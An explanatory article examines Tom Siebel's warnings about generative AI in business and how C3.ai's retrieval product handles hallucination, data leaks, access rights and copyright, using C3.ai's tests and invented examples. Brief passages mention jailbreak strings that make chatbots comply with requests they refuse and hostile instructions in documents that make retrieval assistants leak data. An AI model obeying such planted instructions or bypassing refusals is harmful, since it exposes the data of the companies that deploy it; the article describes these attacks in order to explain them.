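# Tom Siebel on the risks of generative AI in business: hallucination, data security and intellectual property

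## What Siebel said about consumer language models

Tom Siebel is the American founder, chairman and chief executive of C3.ai, which sells artificial intelligence (AI) programs to large businesses and government agencies. In 2023 and 2024, as interest in ChatGPT first surged, he repeatedly told investors that it and similar chatbots were unfit for such customers. He said they gave random answers, made things up, could not show their sources, leaked secrets and exposed their users to lawsuits. C3.ai was selling its own product, C3 Generative AI, which he presented as the solution to these problems.

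Siebel worked at Oracle, the database company, in the 1980s. In 1993 he co-founded Siebel Systems, whose software tracked businesses' customers and sales, and Oracle bought it in 2006. C3.ai dates from 2009 and was called C3 IoT until June 2019, according to the company profile accompanying C3 AI's *Earnings Call Transcript* for the quarter to July 2025. Much of its business is prediction. Its software for the US Air Force, for example, forecasts which aircraft need maintenance. Wccftech's *C3 AI Chairperson* describes two main products, a platform with ready-made AI applications and a generative AI service that lets staff ask questions about their company's data.

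### Chatbots and company records

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and Google's rival Bard both ran on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from a very large body of text. Given a question, an LLM assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because of this randomness, the same question can produce different answers. The process selects likely text without checking it against a record, so it can produce fluent but false statements, which engineers call hallucinations.

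A consumer LLM is a public chatbot that people use without their employer's data, access rights or contract terms. In C3 AI's *AI Q2 2024 Earnings Call* on 6 December 2023, Siebel illustrated its limits with the example of a general who wants to know which aircraft at Travis Air Force Base are fit to fly. A chatbot that has learned only from public text cannot answer, because the facts are in a maintenance database and keep changing. Software that works from the organisation's own records first looks up the facts, ideally after checking that the user may see them, and then has the LLM put the result into a sentence. When the software searches documents for relevant passages and the LLM writes from those, the design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

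### How the list grew

Siebel made his case mainly on earnings calls, where a listed company's managers present quarterly results and take questions from analysts. C3.ai's fiscal year ends on 30 April (C3 AI, *Turnaround on track*, 2026), so a call with "Q2 2024" in its title took place in December 2023.

Siebel first listed his objections to consumer language models on 31 May 2023, two months after C3 Generative AI went on sale. In C3 AI's *AI Q4 2023 Earnings Call*, Patrick Walravens, an analyst at JMP Securities, asked what hallucination was and how the company prevented it. Siebel said that LLMs could typically read only text, web pages and some computer code, and that their answers were random: "Every time you ask the question, you get a different answer." Their answers also lacked traceability, meaning users couldn't trace them back to source records. When an LLM had no answer, he said,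 "it just kind of wings it". He also warned of data exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of confidential data out of a company. His only evidence for this risk was the remark "see Samsung for details". He called consistent, traceable answers without leaks or inventions "table stakes for any large commercial or government installation".

By 6 September 2023 Siebel was speaking of "crippling problems that prevent the widespread industry adoption of LLMs". He raised two new ones in C3 AI's *AI Q1 2024 Earnings Call*, the first of which was cyberattack. He pointed to work by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, on "really troubling cyber security problems" with LLMs. He probably had in mind a July 2023 paper in which Kolter and colleagues generated strings of characters that made chatbots comply with requests they normally refuse. This is a real weakness, but exploiting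 it is not the same as breaking into the company that uses the chatbot. The damage it can do depends on what data and tools the company has connected to the model.

The other addition was IP liability, the risk of being sued for using other people's protected work. Siebel had mentioned IP in May too, but then he was promising that a customer's *own* intellectual property would not leak. Now he warned of "virtually unlimited IP liability" from LLMs that had learned from other people's material. A company could easily suffer one of these problems without the other.

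Siebel added access control, the rules that decide which user may see which data, to the list more gradually. In May he presented it only as a feature of C3's product. In September he put it among the problems that he said C3 had solved and its rivals had not, and in December he complained explicitly that the chief executive and "the person on the factory floor" would get the same information. The complaint makes sense if a company loads its files into a system that gives every user the same access, but it is an odd one to make about a consumer LLM, which holds none of the company's records. Siebel tended to switch between criticizing public chatbots and criticizing rival business products without saying so.

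On 6 December, Siebel told C3 AI's investors that the company could deal with what he called the "disqualifying hobgoblins" keeping generative AI out of government, defence, intelligence and private business. He again listed the problems: random answers, no traceability, hallucination ("extraordinarily problematic"), unenforced access controls, exfiltration, cyber threats and IP liability. He was more specific about IP liability than before, saying that the owners of the rights to weather data and stock prices on the internet would want money for them, and that litigation firms would build big businesses on such disputes over the next ten years.

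The machine-made transcript of that call twice has Siebel calling LLM answers "sarcastic". He almost certainly said "stochastic", meaning subject to chance. The first time, he adds "They're random" immediately afterward, and he used the phrase "stochastic optimization" on other calls.

Siebel became stricter over the months about which of these faults would keep a product out altogether. In May he called invented answers "clearly unacceptable for any commercial or serious government application" and treated the other items as minimum requirements. In December he named cybersecurity, hallucination and information security as the reasons why many organisations would not allow any generative AI application. On 28 February 2024, in C3 AI's *AI Q3 2024 Earnings Call*, Sanjit Singh of Morgan Stanley asked how C3's version of RAG differed from everyone else's, and Siebel gave the whole list again.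 He said of exfiltration, "This is what is stopping these applications from being installed everywhere." He called IP liability "unbounded" and said no responsible organisation could accept it. He concluded that a product with even one of these faults "does not get installed", whether the customer is Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Koch Industries, the Air Force or the CIA.

That last claim is too strong. The reasons Siebel had just mentioned included handling only text, or only text and images, but in December he had described the edition of C3 Generative AI on Amazon's online marketplace as one that "basically handles documents like every other LLM". By that standard, one of his own products would also have been out of the question for a serious organisation. It is more defensible to say that hallucination, leakage and missing access controls could each cause a project in a bank or a defence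 agency to fail, while the remaining items were reasons to prefer one supplier over another.

### The case against a single model

Siebel also argued that no company should depend on a single LLM. This argument concerns how companies buy LLMs and would hold even if the models were flawless. In September 2023, C3 Generative AI worked with eight, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, and he told C3 AI's investors that customers could exchange one for another "at will" while their applications kept running.

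In December, Siebel gave two reasons not to depend on a single LLM. The first was that models were improving so fast that next week's might be ten times better than this week's, so to "hook your wagon on any specific LLM is kind of crazy". The second was that a provider could fail, or "make some announcement on Friday and be gone on Monday". The transcript then has "so you'll put AI for detail", which was very likely "see OpenAI for details", given his habit of saying "see Samsung for details". OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November, and by the Monday most of the staff were threatening to leave. Siebel said that almost all the products on offer were tied to one LLM, except Amazon's Bedrock, which offers models from several companies.

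The advice was sensible in a market where the best model changed every few months, but switching is harder than Siebel made it sound. Two LLMs given the same instructions and documents can produce different answers, so a careful customer has to retest an application after each switch. Switching "at will" is also hard to reconcile with the promise that the same question always gets the same answer. And if the application can run on any LLM but only on C3.ai's platform, the customer still depends on a single supplier.

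### What he praised and what he sold

In the December call, Siebel described ChatGPT and Bard as "excellent products" while complaining about their answers. Asked by Timothy Horan of Oppenheimer what productivity gains to expect, he replied, "holy moly, they're going to be staggering", for lawyers, estate agents and physicians as much as for people who run paper machines or command infantry. He thought businesses that went without generative AI would lose to competitors that used it. He was dismissive of consumer chatbots as toys, and said in February that the computing capacity then being built was not there to "write Christmas cards in the style of Charles Dickens".

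Siebel also welcomed companies' scrutiny of AI applications. In December he told C3 AI's investors that virtually every company had, in the previous three to six months, set up an AI governance function to assess these applications and decide which ones it may install. This added a step to each sale, and he conceded that it had pushed the quarter's revenue slightly below the middle of C3 AI's forecast range. "But get over it", he said; the scrutiny was healthy and C3 AI was "all for it". He predicted that every AI vendor would soon report the same delay. When a Needham analyst asked in February whether sales were taking longer than in the previous quarter, Siebel said that nothing had changed, perhaps only because the extra step had become routine.

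Supporting the governance bodies cost him some revenue in the short run, and he deserves credit for saying so plainly. It also suited him. A committee with the task of rejecting unsafe AI is an ideal audience for a list of disqualifying faults, particularly when the person who wrote the list sells a product without them. Every complaint he made had its remedy in C3 Generative AI:

| Complaint | First raised | Remedy Siebel claimed |
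|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 31 May 2023 | The same answer every time, for everyone entitled to ask |
| No traceability | 31 May 2023 | A click leads to the source |
| Hallucination | 31 May 2023 | A reply of "I don't know" in place of an invention |
| Data exfiltration | 31 May 2023 | A "firewall" between the LLM and the data |
| Text only | 31 May 2023 | Images, sensor readings and business databases as well |
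| Cyberattack | 6 September 2023 | The same separation, with encryption and stricter log-in checks |
| IP liability | 6 September 2023 | The LLM works only from data the customer owns or licenses |
| Weak access control | 6 September 2023 | The customer's existing rules apply to every question |
| Dependence on one LLM | 6 September 2023 | Customers can exchange models |

A few customers had decided after a pilot (a short paid trial) to build their own systems out of what Siebel called "a bunch of tinker toys". He told C3 AI's investors in September that "they'll be back" because they would run into the same random answers, leaks, security holes and infringement claims.

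Siebel's warnings can be true without his remedies fully solving the problems. In December he called the problems "inherent in these large language models". C3 Generative AI ran on the same models as its competitors, and he said in September that it used them only for "interacting with you and me to handle the natural language". His case thus depends on the software around the LLM. If the faults are inherent, that software can limit what the model sees and check some of what it writes, but the model can still misstate an answer when putting it into words.

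### From 2025 to 2026

Siebel was still repeating a version of the list in February 2025. In C3 AI's *AI Q3 2025 Earnings Call* he named hallucination, narrow data sources, exfiltration, cyberattack and IP liability, but no longer mentioned random answers or missing sources. He applied the same criticisms to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. He said C3 AI had "really solved all those problems", then had the company's software deliver much of the quarterly briefing, drawing on its recent results and call scripts.

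Later that year he stepped down as chief executive because of his health and became executive chairman, and Stephen Ehikian succeeded him. He was not among the company's speakers on 25 February 2026 in C3 AI's *C3.ai, Inc. (AI) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). He returned as chief executive that spring with his health problems "largely resolved", according to Constellation Research's *C3.ai's Siebel returns as CEO*.

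On 3 June 2026, after his return, Siebel talked about restructuring and a sales performance he called "unspeakably horrible", according to C3 AI's *Q4 2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). He did not bring up hallucination, leaks or copyright, even while describing how C3.ai's own programmers, lawyers and finance staff had taken up AI tools. On the call of 2 December 2026, he announced a change in what the company sells. The financial news site 24/7 Wall St. (2026), in *C3.ai CEO Siebel declares C3 Code the company's only product*, quotes him as saying that C3 Code, a tool for building AI applications, "is the product".

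## Hallucination and traceability: what C3.ai promised and what retrieval can do

For any question, an LLM assigns some continuations a higher probability than others, even if it was never given the facts. It can therefore answer a question about a company's inventory with a number and the word "pallets", because answers to such questions usually look like that. "I don't know" is also a possible continuation, and developers can make it more likely through training. But if they reward right answers and give nothing for refusals, training will favor guessing.

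C3 AI's *Can the Generative AI Hallucination Problem be Overcome?* (2023) describes a consumer chatbot that wrongly answered 12 when someone at the company asked how many storeys the company's building had. The article attributes such errors to the unverified internet material that LLMs learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, since a model trained only on true sentences could still give the wrong number for a building that none of them mentioned.

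An invention with no basis in any source, like the 12 storeys, is an extrinsic hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts source material that the model has. Retrieval helps most with extrinsic hallucinations because it supplies the missing facts, and less with intrinsic ones because the LLM must still read and restate those facts. For intrinsic hallucinations, C3 AI recommended extra training and carefully written instructions to "mitigate the issue". A few paragraphs later, it wrote that C3 Generative AI "by design eliminates hallucinations".

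### How the product finds an answer

Siebel outlined the design on C3 AI's call on 31 May 2023, when Patrick Walravens asked him how C3.ai prevented hallucination. The platform first combines a company's documents, tables, images and sensor readings into what Siebel called "a unified federated image". A neural network then turns these data into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and a vector database stores them. Siebel said "kind of a firewall" separates the database from the LLM.

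According to C3 AI's product manual, *C3 Generative AI Architecture*, the software extracts the text from each file, splits it into short passages and computes a vector for each one. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors, so the software can match a question about "engine overheating" to a passage about a "thermal spike".

When a user asks something, the software turns the question into a vector as well and looks for the passages closest to it. Most retrieval systems measure closeness by cosine similarity, according to Patterns.dev's *AI Field Guide*:

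cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. The top of the fraction multiplies their matching entries and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. A score of 1 means they point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little to do with each other. For an invented question vector (3, 4), a passage at (4, 3) scores (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while one at (4, −3) scores (12 − 12) / 25 = 0. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

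The software can then discard passages below a minimum score. Cloudflare's *Retrieval configuration* describes such a setting, between 0 and 1, in Cloudflare's search product. In February 2024, C3 AI said that its product similarly answers "I don't know" when "the relevance threshold is not met". This is the mechanism behind Siebel's promise that the system admits ignorance. It is weaker than it sounds because the score measures whether a passage is about the right subject, not whether it contains the answer or is true. Raising the threshold causes more refusals, including for some questions that the documents do answer, while lowering it lets in passages that are only loosely related.

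If any passages remain, the software adds them to the LLM's instructions, the LLM writes an answer from them, and the user gets a link to the source. So the firewall still lets the LLM receive company data in the retrieved passages. The LLM also writes the answer, although C3.ai's marketing sometimes suggested otherwise.

For questions about figures in a database, the software can instead translate the question into a database query, run it and pass the result to the LLM. For "How many engines failed last month?", the query counts the matching rows. This is more dependable than having an LLM pick a number out of prose, but the query can still use the wrong column, site or month.

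The manual also describes an agent that chooses among such tools. In its example, a user asks "Who is Tom Siebel?" The company's data contain nothing relevant, so the agent searches the web. The user then gets an answer from outside the company instead of the "I don't know" that Siebel promised in 2023.

### One question, four outcomes

In an undated article introducing the product, C3 AI suggested a user might ask, "What is the remaining inventory in our Southern France distribution center?" Suppose the centre is in Nîmes and holds 4,200 cases today, and the software looks for the answer in daily stock reports. All the details in this table are invented.

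| What happens | Passage the LLM receives | Answer | What the source link reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | Nîmes, today: 4,200 cases in stock | 4,200 | The answer matches |
| Wrong passage | Lyon, today: 6,900 cases in stock, some bound for southern France | 6,900 | The wrong city, as soon as the reader opens it |
| Outdated record | Nîmes, last Friday: 5,100 cases in stock | 5,100 | The error, if the reader checks the date |
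| Misread passage | Nîmes, today: 4,200 cases in stock, 1,500 more on order | 5,700 | The error, if the reader rereads the figures |

When the LLM uses the Lyon report or Friday's report, it restates its source faithfully but still gives the wrong answer. Similarity scores do little to exclude the old report, because stock reports from the same warehouse use nearly the same words every day. In *C3 Generative AI*, Graham Neubig (2023), a Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist who worked with C3.ai on the product, mentions a better safeguard, filters that favour newer documents. These filters work only if the files carry the right dates.

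Siebel's promise of deterministic answers does not help here either. Engineers can make an LLM's output repeatable, for instance by having the software always choose the most probable next word. Everyone who asks about Nîmes then gets 5,100 until someone loads the new report. Users who get varying answers can at least tell that something is wrong, but two colleagues who both get 5,100 may take the second answer as confirmation of the first. Repeatability is still useful because it lets engineers reproduce an error and check that they have fixed it.

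C3.ai sometimes promised more than repeatability. C3 AI's *What Makes C3 Generative AI Unique* (2024) promises "identical and correct answers" to people who phrase a question in slightly different ways. But different wording produces a different vector, so the system may retrieve different passages.

Traceability is the more useful promise because it lets readers catch all three errors in the table. But it doesn't prevent those errors, and it helps only readers who follow the link. The more carefully they check, the less time the product saves them. C3 AI's datasheet, *C3 Generative AI for Enterprise* (2023), describes every insight as "traceable to ground truth". That overstates what the link provides, because it leads only to a record. If the warehouse staff miscounted, the record is wrong, and so is any answer that matches it.

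### From "hallucination-free" to "minimal" and back

C3.ai made its boldest promise first. On 31 May 2023, C3 AI (2023) told investors in a press release that the product "is hallucination-free", and Siebel said on the call that there was "no risk of LLM caused hallucination". In the same release, the company named the first three customers, Georgia-Pacific, Flint Hills Resources and the US Missile Defense Agency, and said that their applications should go live in the quarter ending in July, which had already begun. The promise therefore described a design that these customers had not yet put to daily use.

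Over one week around the start of September, the company's claims about hallucination came in at least three strengths. The article that says the product "eliminates" hallucinations appeared on 31 August. The datasheet, whose code suggests a date of 5 September, promises "hallucination free responses". On C3 AI's call on 6 September, Siebel said that the company had "almost eliminated any risk of hallucination", and in the next sentence that the product "basically does not hallucinate". The same day, SiliconANGLE's *C3 AI releases 28 domain-specific generative AI models* (2023) quoted Nikhil Krishnan, C3.ai's chief technology officer for products, who said only that retrieval allowed the product "to minimize hallucination".

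In its February 2024 results announcement, C3.ai promised "minimal hallucination". But an article under Krishnan's name, dated 13 September 2024, again promises "No hallucination" and says the product answers only "when it's certain the answer is correct". Some of this text may be older than its date, since it lists models from 2023, such as GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. Even so, C3.ai was still publishing it after adopting the softer wording, and the cautious and absolute claims sometimes came from the same person.

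The company has to be more careful in its annual reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, which requires companies to warn investors of significant risks. C3 AI's *Form 10-K* for the year to April 2023 opens with a summary of selected risks that does not mention false output from AI. Later it warns in general terms that the software may contain "defects or errors". It also says the company was still working with "several beta customers" on C3 Generative AI, weeks after the press release had called the product hallucination-free.

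C3 AI's *Form 10-K* (2026), filed in June 2026, lists the use of AI among its selected risks. It warns that third-party AI connected to the platform could produce "false or 'hallucinatory' inferences" about customers' data, and that inaccurate output could expose C3.ai to legal liability. Yet its product description says that retrieval "grounds every answer in source documents with citations, preventing hallucination". The two passages are hard to reconcile, especially since the report also advertises that customers can run C3 Generative AI on third-party models from OpenAI, Google and others. The warning doesn't prove that the product often fails, though, because lawyers write risk factors to cover unlikely events too.

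### Errors and refusals

"Hallucination-free" is a poor measure of quality even when the claim is true, because a system can avoid errors by refusing to answer, and one that refused every question would be useless. In an invented example, two systems each face 100 questions. System A gets 90 right and 10 wrong. System B gets 80 right and 2 wrong, and refuses 18. A has the higher accuracy, but its error rate is 10% against B's 2%. A bank would probably choose B, and a marketing department looking for ideas might choose A.

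To its credit, C3.ai keeps the two rates separate in its own tests. Its graders give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal where an answer existed and −1 for a wrong answer, and they count every wrong answer as a hallucination. This definition is stricter than one some sellers might prefer, which would not count an accurate summary of an outdated report as a hallucination.

In November 2023, Neubig reported the first detailed results, from a test of 70 questions about a manufacturer's technical manuals. C3 Generative AI answered 93% correctly and 7%, or about five questions, incorrectly. It never declined to answer, so the safeguard that should have produced "I don't know" caught none of the errors. ChatGPT answered 37% correctly and 19% incorrectly, and declined the other 44%, far more than you would expect from Siebel's remark that LLMs just "wing it".

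The comparison with ChatGPT favors C3.ai because retrieval gave its product the manuals to work from. A fairer comparison is with a standard retrieval system in the same test, which got 77% of the questions right and 11% wrong, and found no answer to another 11%. C3.ai's additions were a real improvement on that system, but mostly because they turned refusals into right answers. The number of errors fell only from about eight to five. With so few questions, five errors are compatible with a true error rate between about 3% and 16%.

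Neubig also described a project for a large agricultural company, in which accuracy rose from 12% to 88% over four weeks of adjustments. This suggests that much of the product's quality comes from work on each customer's data. The weekly figures also suggest that the engineers adjusted the system to the same questions they scored it on. If so, its accuracy on new questions may well be lower.

C3.ai published more tests in August 2024, in a post by Jayanthi and Juban (2024). One used 75 questions from an industrial customer, including 20 that the documents could not answer. The product recognised 18 of those 20 and invented answers to the other two. Another test compared four LLMs in a system for a state or local government, with 50 answerable and 30 unanswerable questions. C3 AI gave the results as percentages, from which these counts follow:

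| LLM | Wrong, of 50 answerable | Refused, of 50 answerable | Invented, of 30 unanswerable | All errors, of 80 | Total error rate as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude v1 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 27 (34%) | 22% |
| Claude v2 | 4 | 12 | 22 | 26 (33%) | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 14 | 4 | 2 | 16 (20%) | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 13 (16%) | 11% |

For three of the four models, the published total is lower than the sum of its parts. This is probably a mistake, since the shares of right answers do roughly add up. By either figure, the best model gave a wrong answer to at least one question in ten.

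Claude v2 refused 12 questions that the documents could answer and invented answers to 22 that they could not. GPT-3.5 invented only two answers. If the relevance threshold decided when to say "I don't know", all four models would have refused the same questions, assuming the rest of the system stayed the same. The choice of LLM mattered a great deal, which weakens Siebel's claim that the surrounding software removes the problem.

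All these figures come from C3.ai or people working with it, and the models are long out of date, so the figures are weak evidence of the product's error rate for customers in 2026. But they show that the absolute promise was false during the period when the company made it. C3.ai published Neubig's 7% figure on its own website six months after Siebel told investors there was no risk.

Sellers of legal research software made similar promises. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested them in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) and found that retrieval reduced errors but did not eliminate them. C3.ai's own tests show the same pattern.

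A customer can measure the error rate on its own data with a tool in C3.ai's software, described in C3 AI's *Retrieval Evaluation*. The customer writes questions with expected answers and sources, runs them through the system and marks each result positive or negative. The software then calculates the accuracy. Because there are only two marks, a refusal to answer and an invented answer can both count as negative, though a bank or a defence agency would need to count them separately.

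## Data leaks, access rights and copyright

Even an AI system that never gives a wrong answer can leak a company's secrets or get the company sued. Siebel usually listed leaks, access rights and copyright together, but the harm arises differently in each case, and C3.ai's design helps much more with some than with others.

### What happened at Samsung

Siebel's only example of a leak was Samsung. In spring 2023 the company's semiconductor division lifted a ban on ChatGPT, and within 20 days its employees had leaked confidential material three times, according to Fox Business' *Samsung employees reportedly leaked sensitive info on ChatGPT by accident*. CIO Dive, citing the original report in The Economist Korea, says one employee pasted in faulty source code from a program that downloads factory measurement data and asked for a fix, another wanted to improve code that identifies defective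 equipment, and a third turned a phone recording of a meeting into text and asked for minutes.

Samsung first limited each question to 1,024 bytes and began investigating the employees, according to Dissent's partial translation of the Korean report, *Concerns turned into reality* (2023). That limit, about 170 words in English, is short enough to block the transcript of a whole meeting, but not a password or a short formula. On 1 May Samsung banned such chatbots at work, and it later described the ban as temporary, according to Gordon's *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (2023).

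On C3 AI's call on 31 May, Siebel told investors that Samsung had found "all of their proprietary information" on the internet. (The transcript has "not published on the Internet", but he almost certainly said "now published".) This was a large exaggeration, because the employees had disclosed only some code and one meeting, and only to OpenAI. The material was in real danger of spreading further, since OpenAI said it could train its models on ChatGPT conversations, and models sometimes reproduce their training text. But OpenAI would have had to train on Samsung's code, and someone would have had to get the model to repeat it. None of these reports mentions either happening.

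Samsung's leak is also a poor example of the "LLM-caused" exfiltration that C3.ai promised to prevent, because employees caused it by typing into ChatGPT. C3.ai's software sits between a model and a company's databases, and it can't stop anyone from opening ChatGPT in another browser tab. A company can block the site or give its staff an approved tool good enough to keep them away from it. C3 Generative AI might serve as that tool for questions about company records, but the Samsung employees wanted help fixing code and writing minutes. Samsung planned to build tools for translating and summarising documents, according to Gordon.

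OpenAI had begun to deal with the problem before Siebel raised it. Since 1 March 2023 it had, by default, not trained on data that other companies' software sent to its models. In late April it announced that ChatGPT users would be able to opt out of training and that business subscribers would be opted out automatically. On 28 August it launched ChatGPT Enterprise, a paid version for companies, and promised not to train on their conversations. Nine days later Siebel again told investors to "see Samsung for details". Oracle, his former employer, announced its own generative AI service for businesses in September and likewise promised to keep customers' data "secure and private" (Oracle, 2023).

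For companies that paid for them, these offers largely removed the risk that a supplier would train on their data, but suppliers still kept copies for other reasons. In its copyright suit against OpenAI, The New York Times demanded 20 million private ChatGPT conversations, according to Best Law Firms' *AI's War in the Courtroom*. A buyer therefore needs to know how long a supplier stores conversations as well as whether it trains on them.

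### The firewall between model and data

C3 AI's 2023 datasheet contrasts the product with fine-tuning, in which engineers train an existing LLM further on a company's own documents. A fine-tuned model can absorb confidential details into its parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes. Engineers have no dependable way to apply access rights to facts stored this way, so anyone who can question the model may be able to extract them. C3 AI kept the data in a separate database that the LLM could not browse. This separation is the sound part of what Siebel called a firewall, because it prevents leaks through the model's parameters.

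The word suggests more than that, though, because the LLM still receives the retrieved passages. If a manager asks why a contract is losing money, the LLM may receive a page of the contract and a table of costs. C3.ai also advertised encryption, which protects data in storage and on the way to the model, but the model needs readable text.

How safe those passages are depends on whose computers run the model. In its announcement of 6 September 2023, C3 AI (2023) listed eight options:

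| Option | Developer | Who receives the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | The customer, if it runs the model itself |
| Llama 2 | Meta | The customer, if it runs the model itself |
| Flan-T5 | Google | The customer, if it runs the model itself |
| MPT-7B | MosaicML | The customer, if it runs the model itself |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| GPT-3.5 on Azure | OpenAI | Microsoft |
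| Claude 2 on Bedrock | Anthropic | Amazon |
| PaLM 2 | Google | Google |

Anyone could download the first four, so a customer could keep every passage on its own machines. C3.ai also offered air-gapped installation, on computers with no connection to outside networks, which suits an intelligence agency. With the other four, the passages went to another company, and the customer relied on that company's security and contract terms. This may be acceptable. A business that already keeps its files in Microsoft's cloud adds little risk by sending a few paragraphs to a model there, but it is still trusting Microsoft, as it would if it bought an AI product from Microsoft directly.

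Swapping models "at will" is a security decision as well as a technical one. A customer that moves from Llama 2 on its own servers to GPT-3.5 at OpenAI changes who receives its data, so its security staff should approve the move first.

C3 AI softened its promises about leaks over the summer of 2023, as it did its promises about hallucination. On 31 May it told investors in writing that the product had "no risk of LLM-caused data or IP exfiltration". By 6 September it said only that the firewall was "minimizing the risk". In the datasheet from about the same week, the company promised to "reduce the risk" in the text but listed "No LLM-caused data leakage" among the features. The softer wording is the accurate one, at least for the four hosted models.

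Hostile instructions in documents have caused retrieval assistants to disclose data, which is another reason to avoid the word "no". Siebel said on C3 AI's September call that the security problems in Kolter's research "did not manifest themselves in the C3 solution", but he didn't mention any tests. In its announcement that day, the company claimed only to be "dramatically reducing" the risk of attacks through the LLM.

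### Who may see what

Suppose that the chief executive of a manufacturer and a worker at its Dayton factory both ask, "What is planned for the Dayton plant next year?" The company has three relevant records, all invented here:

| Record | Who may read it | Chief executive | Factory worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board paper: close the plant in June | Executives | Passed to the LLM | Removed |
| Maintenance plan: replace two presses in March | All staff | Passed to the LLM | Passed to the LLM |
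| Safety notice: new guards on all presses in April | Dayton staff and executives | Passed to the LLM | Passed to the LLM |

When each of them logs in, the software looks up that person's access rights. It removes the records the person is not allowed to read, picks the most relevant passages from the rest and gives those to the LLM. Both learn about the presses and the guards, but only the chief executive learns about the closure. Siebel's promise that everyone gets the same answer therefore needs a qualification, which he gave in May when he said that it applied to two people only if "they have the authority".

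The software has to filter the records before the LLM sees them. If the LLM received the board paper along with an instruction not to tell factory workers about it, the paper would stay secret only if the LLM followed that instruction. The software should also filter the records before ranking them. If it first chose the single best passage, which is probably the board paper, and only then checked the worker's rights, it would have nothing left to show and might reply "I don't know", even though the worker is entitled to two of the records.

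C3.ai's datasheet describes "role and exception-based" controls. A role gives rights to everyone in a job, while an exception changes them for one person, such as a Dayton plant manager who is not an executive but has to prepare the closure. This is a good design, and it addresses Siebel's complaint about systems that give the chief executive and factory workers the same information. However, he told investors in May that the product enforces the controls "that are currently in place", which means it also enforces any mistakes in them.

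If an assistant saves the board paper in a folder open to all staff, the filter passes it to the LLM, and the worker can find out that the plant is closing by asking an innocent question. Before the company bought any AI, the worker could have opened that file only by knowing where to look. The opposite mistake, restricting a file too tightly, is harder to notice. If only managers can open the safety notice, the worker gets an answer about the presses that leaves out the guards, and has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

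The stricter log-in checks that C3.ai advertised do not help in either case, because the worker's identity is genuine. A link to the source does not help either, because it leads to a genuine document. The company has to find such mistakes itself, ideally before it connects its files, by asking the same questions from accounts of different ranks.

Permission filtering set C3.ai apart only briefly. On 1 November 2023, Microsoft released Microsoft 365 Copilot to large businesses. It searches a customer's emails and files and shows users only what they already have permission to see. Five weeks later, Siebel complained that access controls were "not in force" in generative AI, but this no longer applied to one of the most prominent products on the market. C3.ai could still claim to cover more kinds of data, such as readings from factory sensors.

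### Copyright and the ten years of lawsuits

The Samsung leaks exposed the company's own material, whereas IP liability arises from copying other people's, which can happen at several points with an LLM. The developer copies books, articles and web pages to train the model. The customer copies documents when it loads them into a retrieval system. The answer may also be a copy, since generative AI sometimes reproduces recognisable pieces of its training data, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini warns.

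C3.ai's answer was that "LLM reasoning is limited to enterprise-owned and enterprise-licensed data". This reduces the risk that the output will copy protected work, since an LLM summarising a company's turbine manuals is unlikely to produce a page of someone's novel. It also gives the customer a reason to check what it loads, because a subscription that lets employees read a market report does not necessarily let the company copy the report into a database and have software rewrite it. However, C3.ai's own product manual describes an agent that searches the web, so the limit is not absolute.

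The limit also does nothing about training, because retrieval only changes what a model reads when it answers. By the time C3.ai's software sends the first passage, the developer has already copied the training texts and the model has learned to write from them. Siebel tended to pass over this. In March 2024 he expected retrieval to solve "IP exposure" along with the other problems on his list, according to Fortune (2024).

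Siebel's prediction of ten years of litigation, made on C3 AI's December 2023 call, was fairly safe. Meyer (2023) described a "real flurry" of copyright suits in July 2023, including those that the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors brought against OpenAI and Meta. JD Supra reported at least twelve suits that year. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) shows 113 suits by 23 May 2026, and its *Map of US Copyright Litigation v. AI companies* (2026) shows 128 by 19 July. Copyright owners have sued at least five of the six developers in the table of C3.ai's models.

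Siebel's examples, weather data and stock prices, were poorly chosen because US copyright does not protect facts such as yesterday's temperature or a closing price. Companies that sell such data rely mainly on contracts. Most plaintiffs in copyright lawsuits over generative AI have been authors, artists, news publishers, and music and film companies.

Their cases depend largely on fair use, a US rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges consider, among other things, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarises two rulings on training LLMs that federal judges in California made in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge thought such training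 would usually be unlawful but ruled for Meta because the authors' lawyers had argued their case poorly. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that both decisions were tied to the evidence in front of the judges. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the settlement won approval in July 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*.

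On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Ross Intelligence, a defunct startup that had used material from Thomson Reuters' legal database, Westlaw, to build its own research tool. Mills probably reads the ruling too broadly in taking it to mean that AI training is not fair use wherever owners sell licences for it or are beginning to. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, although lawyers expect to test its reasoning in the pending AI suits soon. In New York, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which speaks for copyright owners, was still filing arguments in October against OpenAI's request to win without a trial. US courts had not settled whether AI training is fair use by 5 November, as Williams reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

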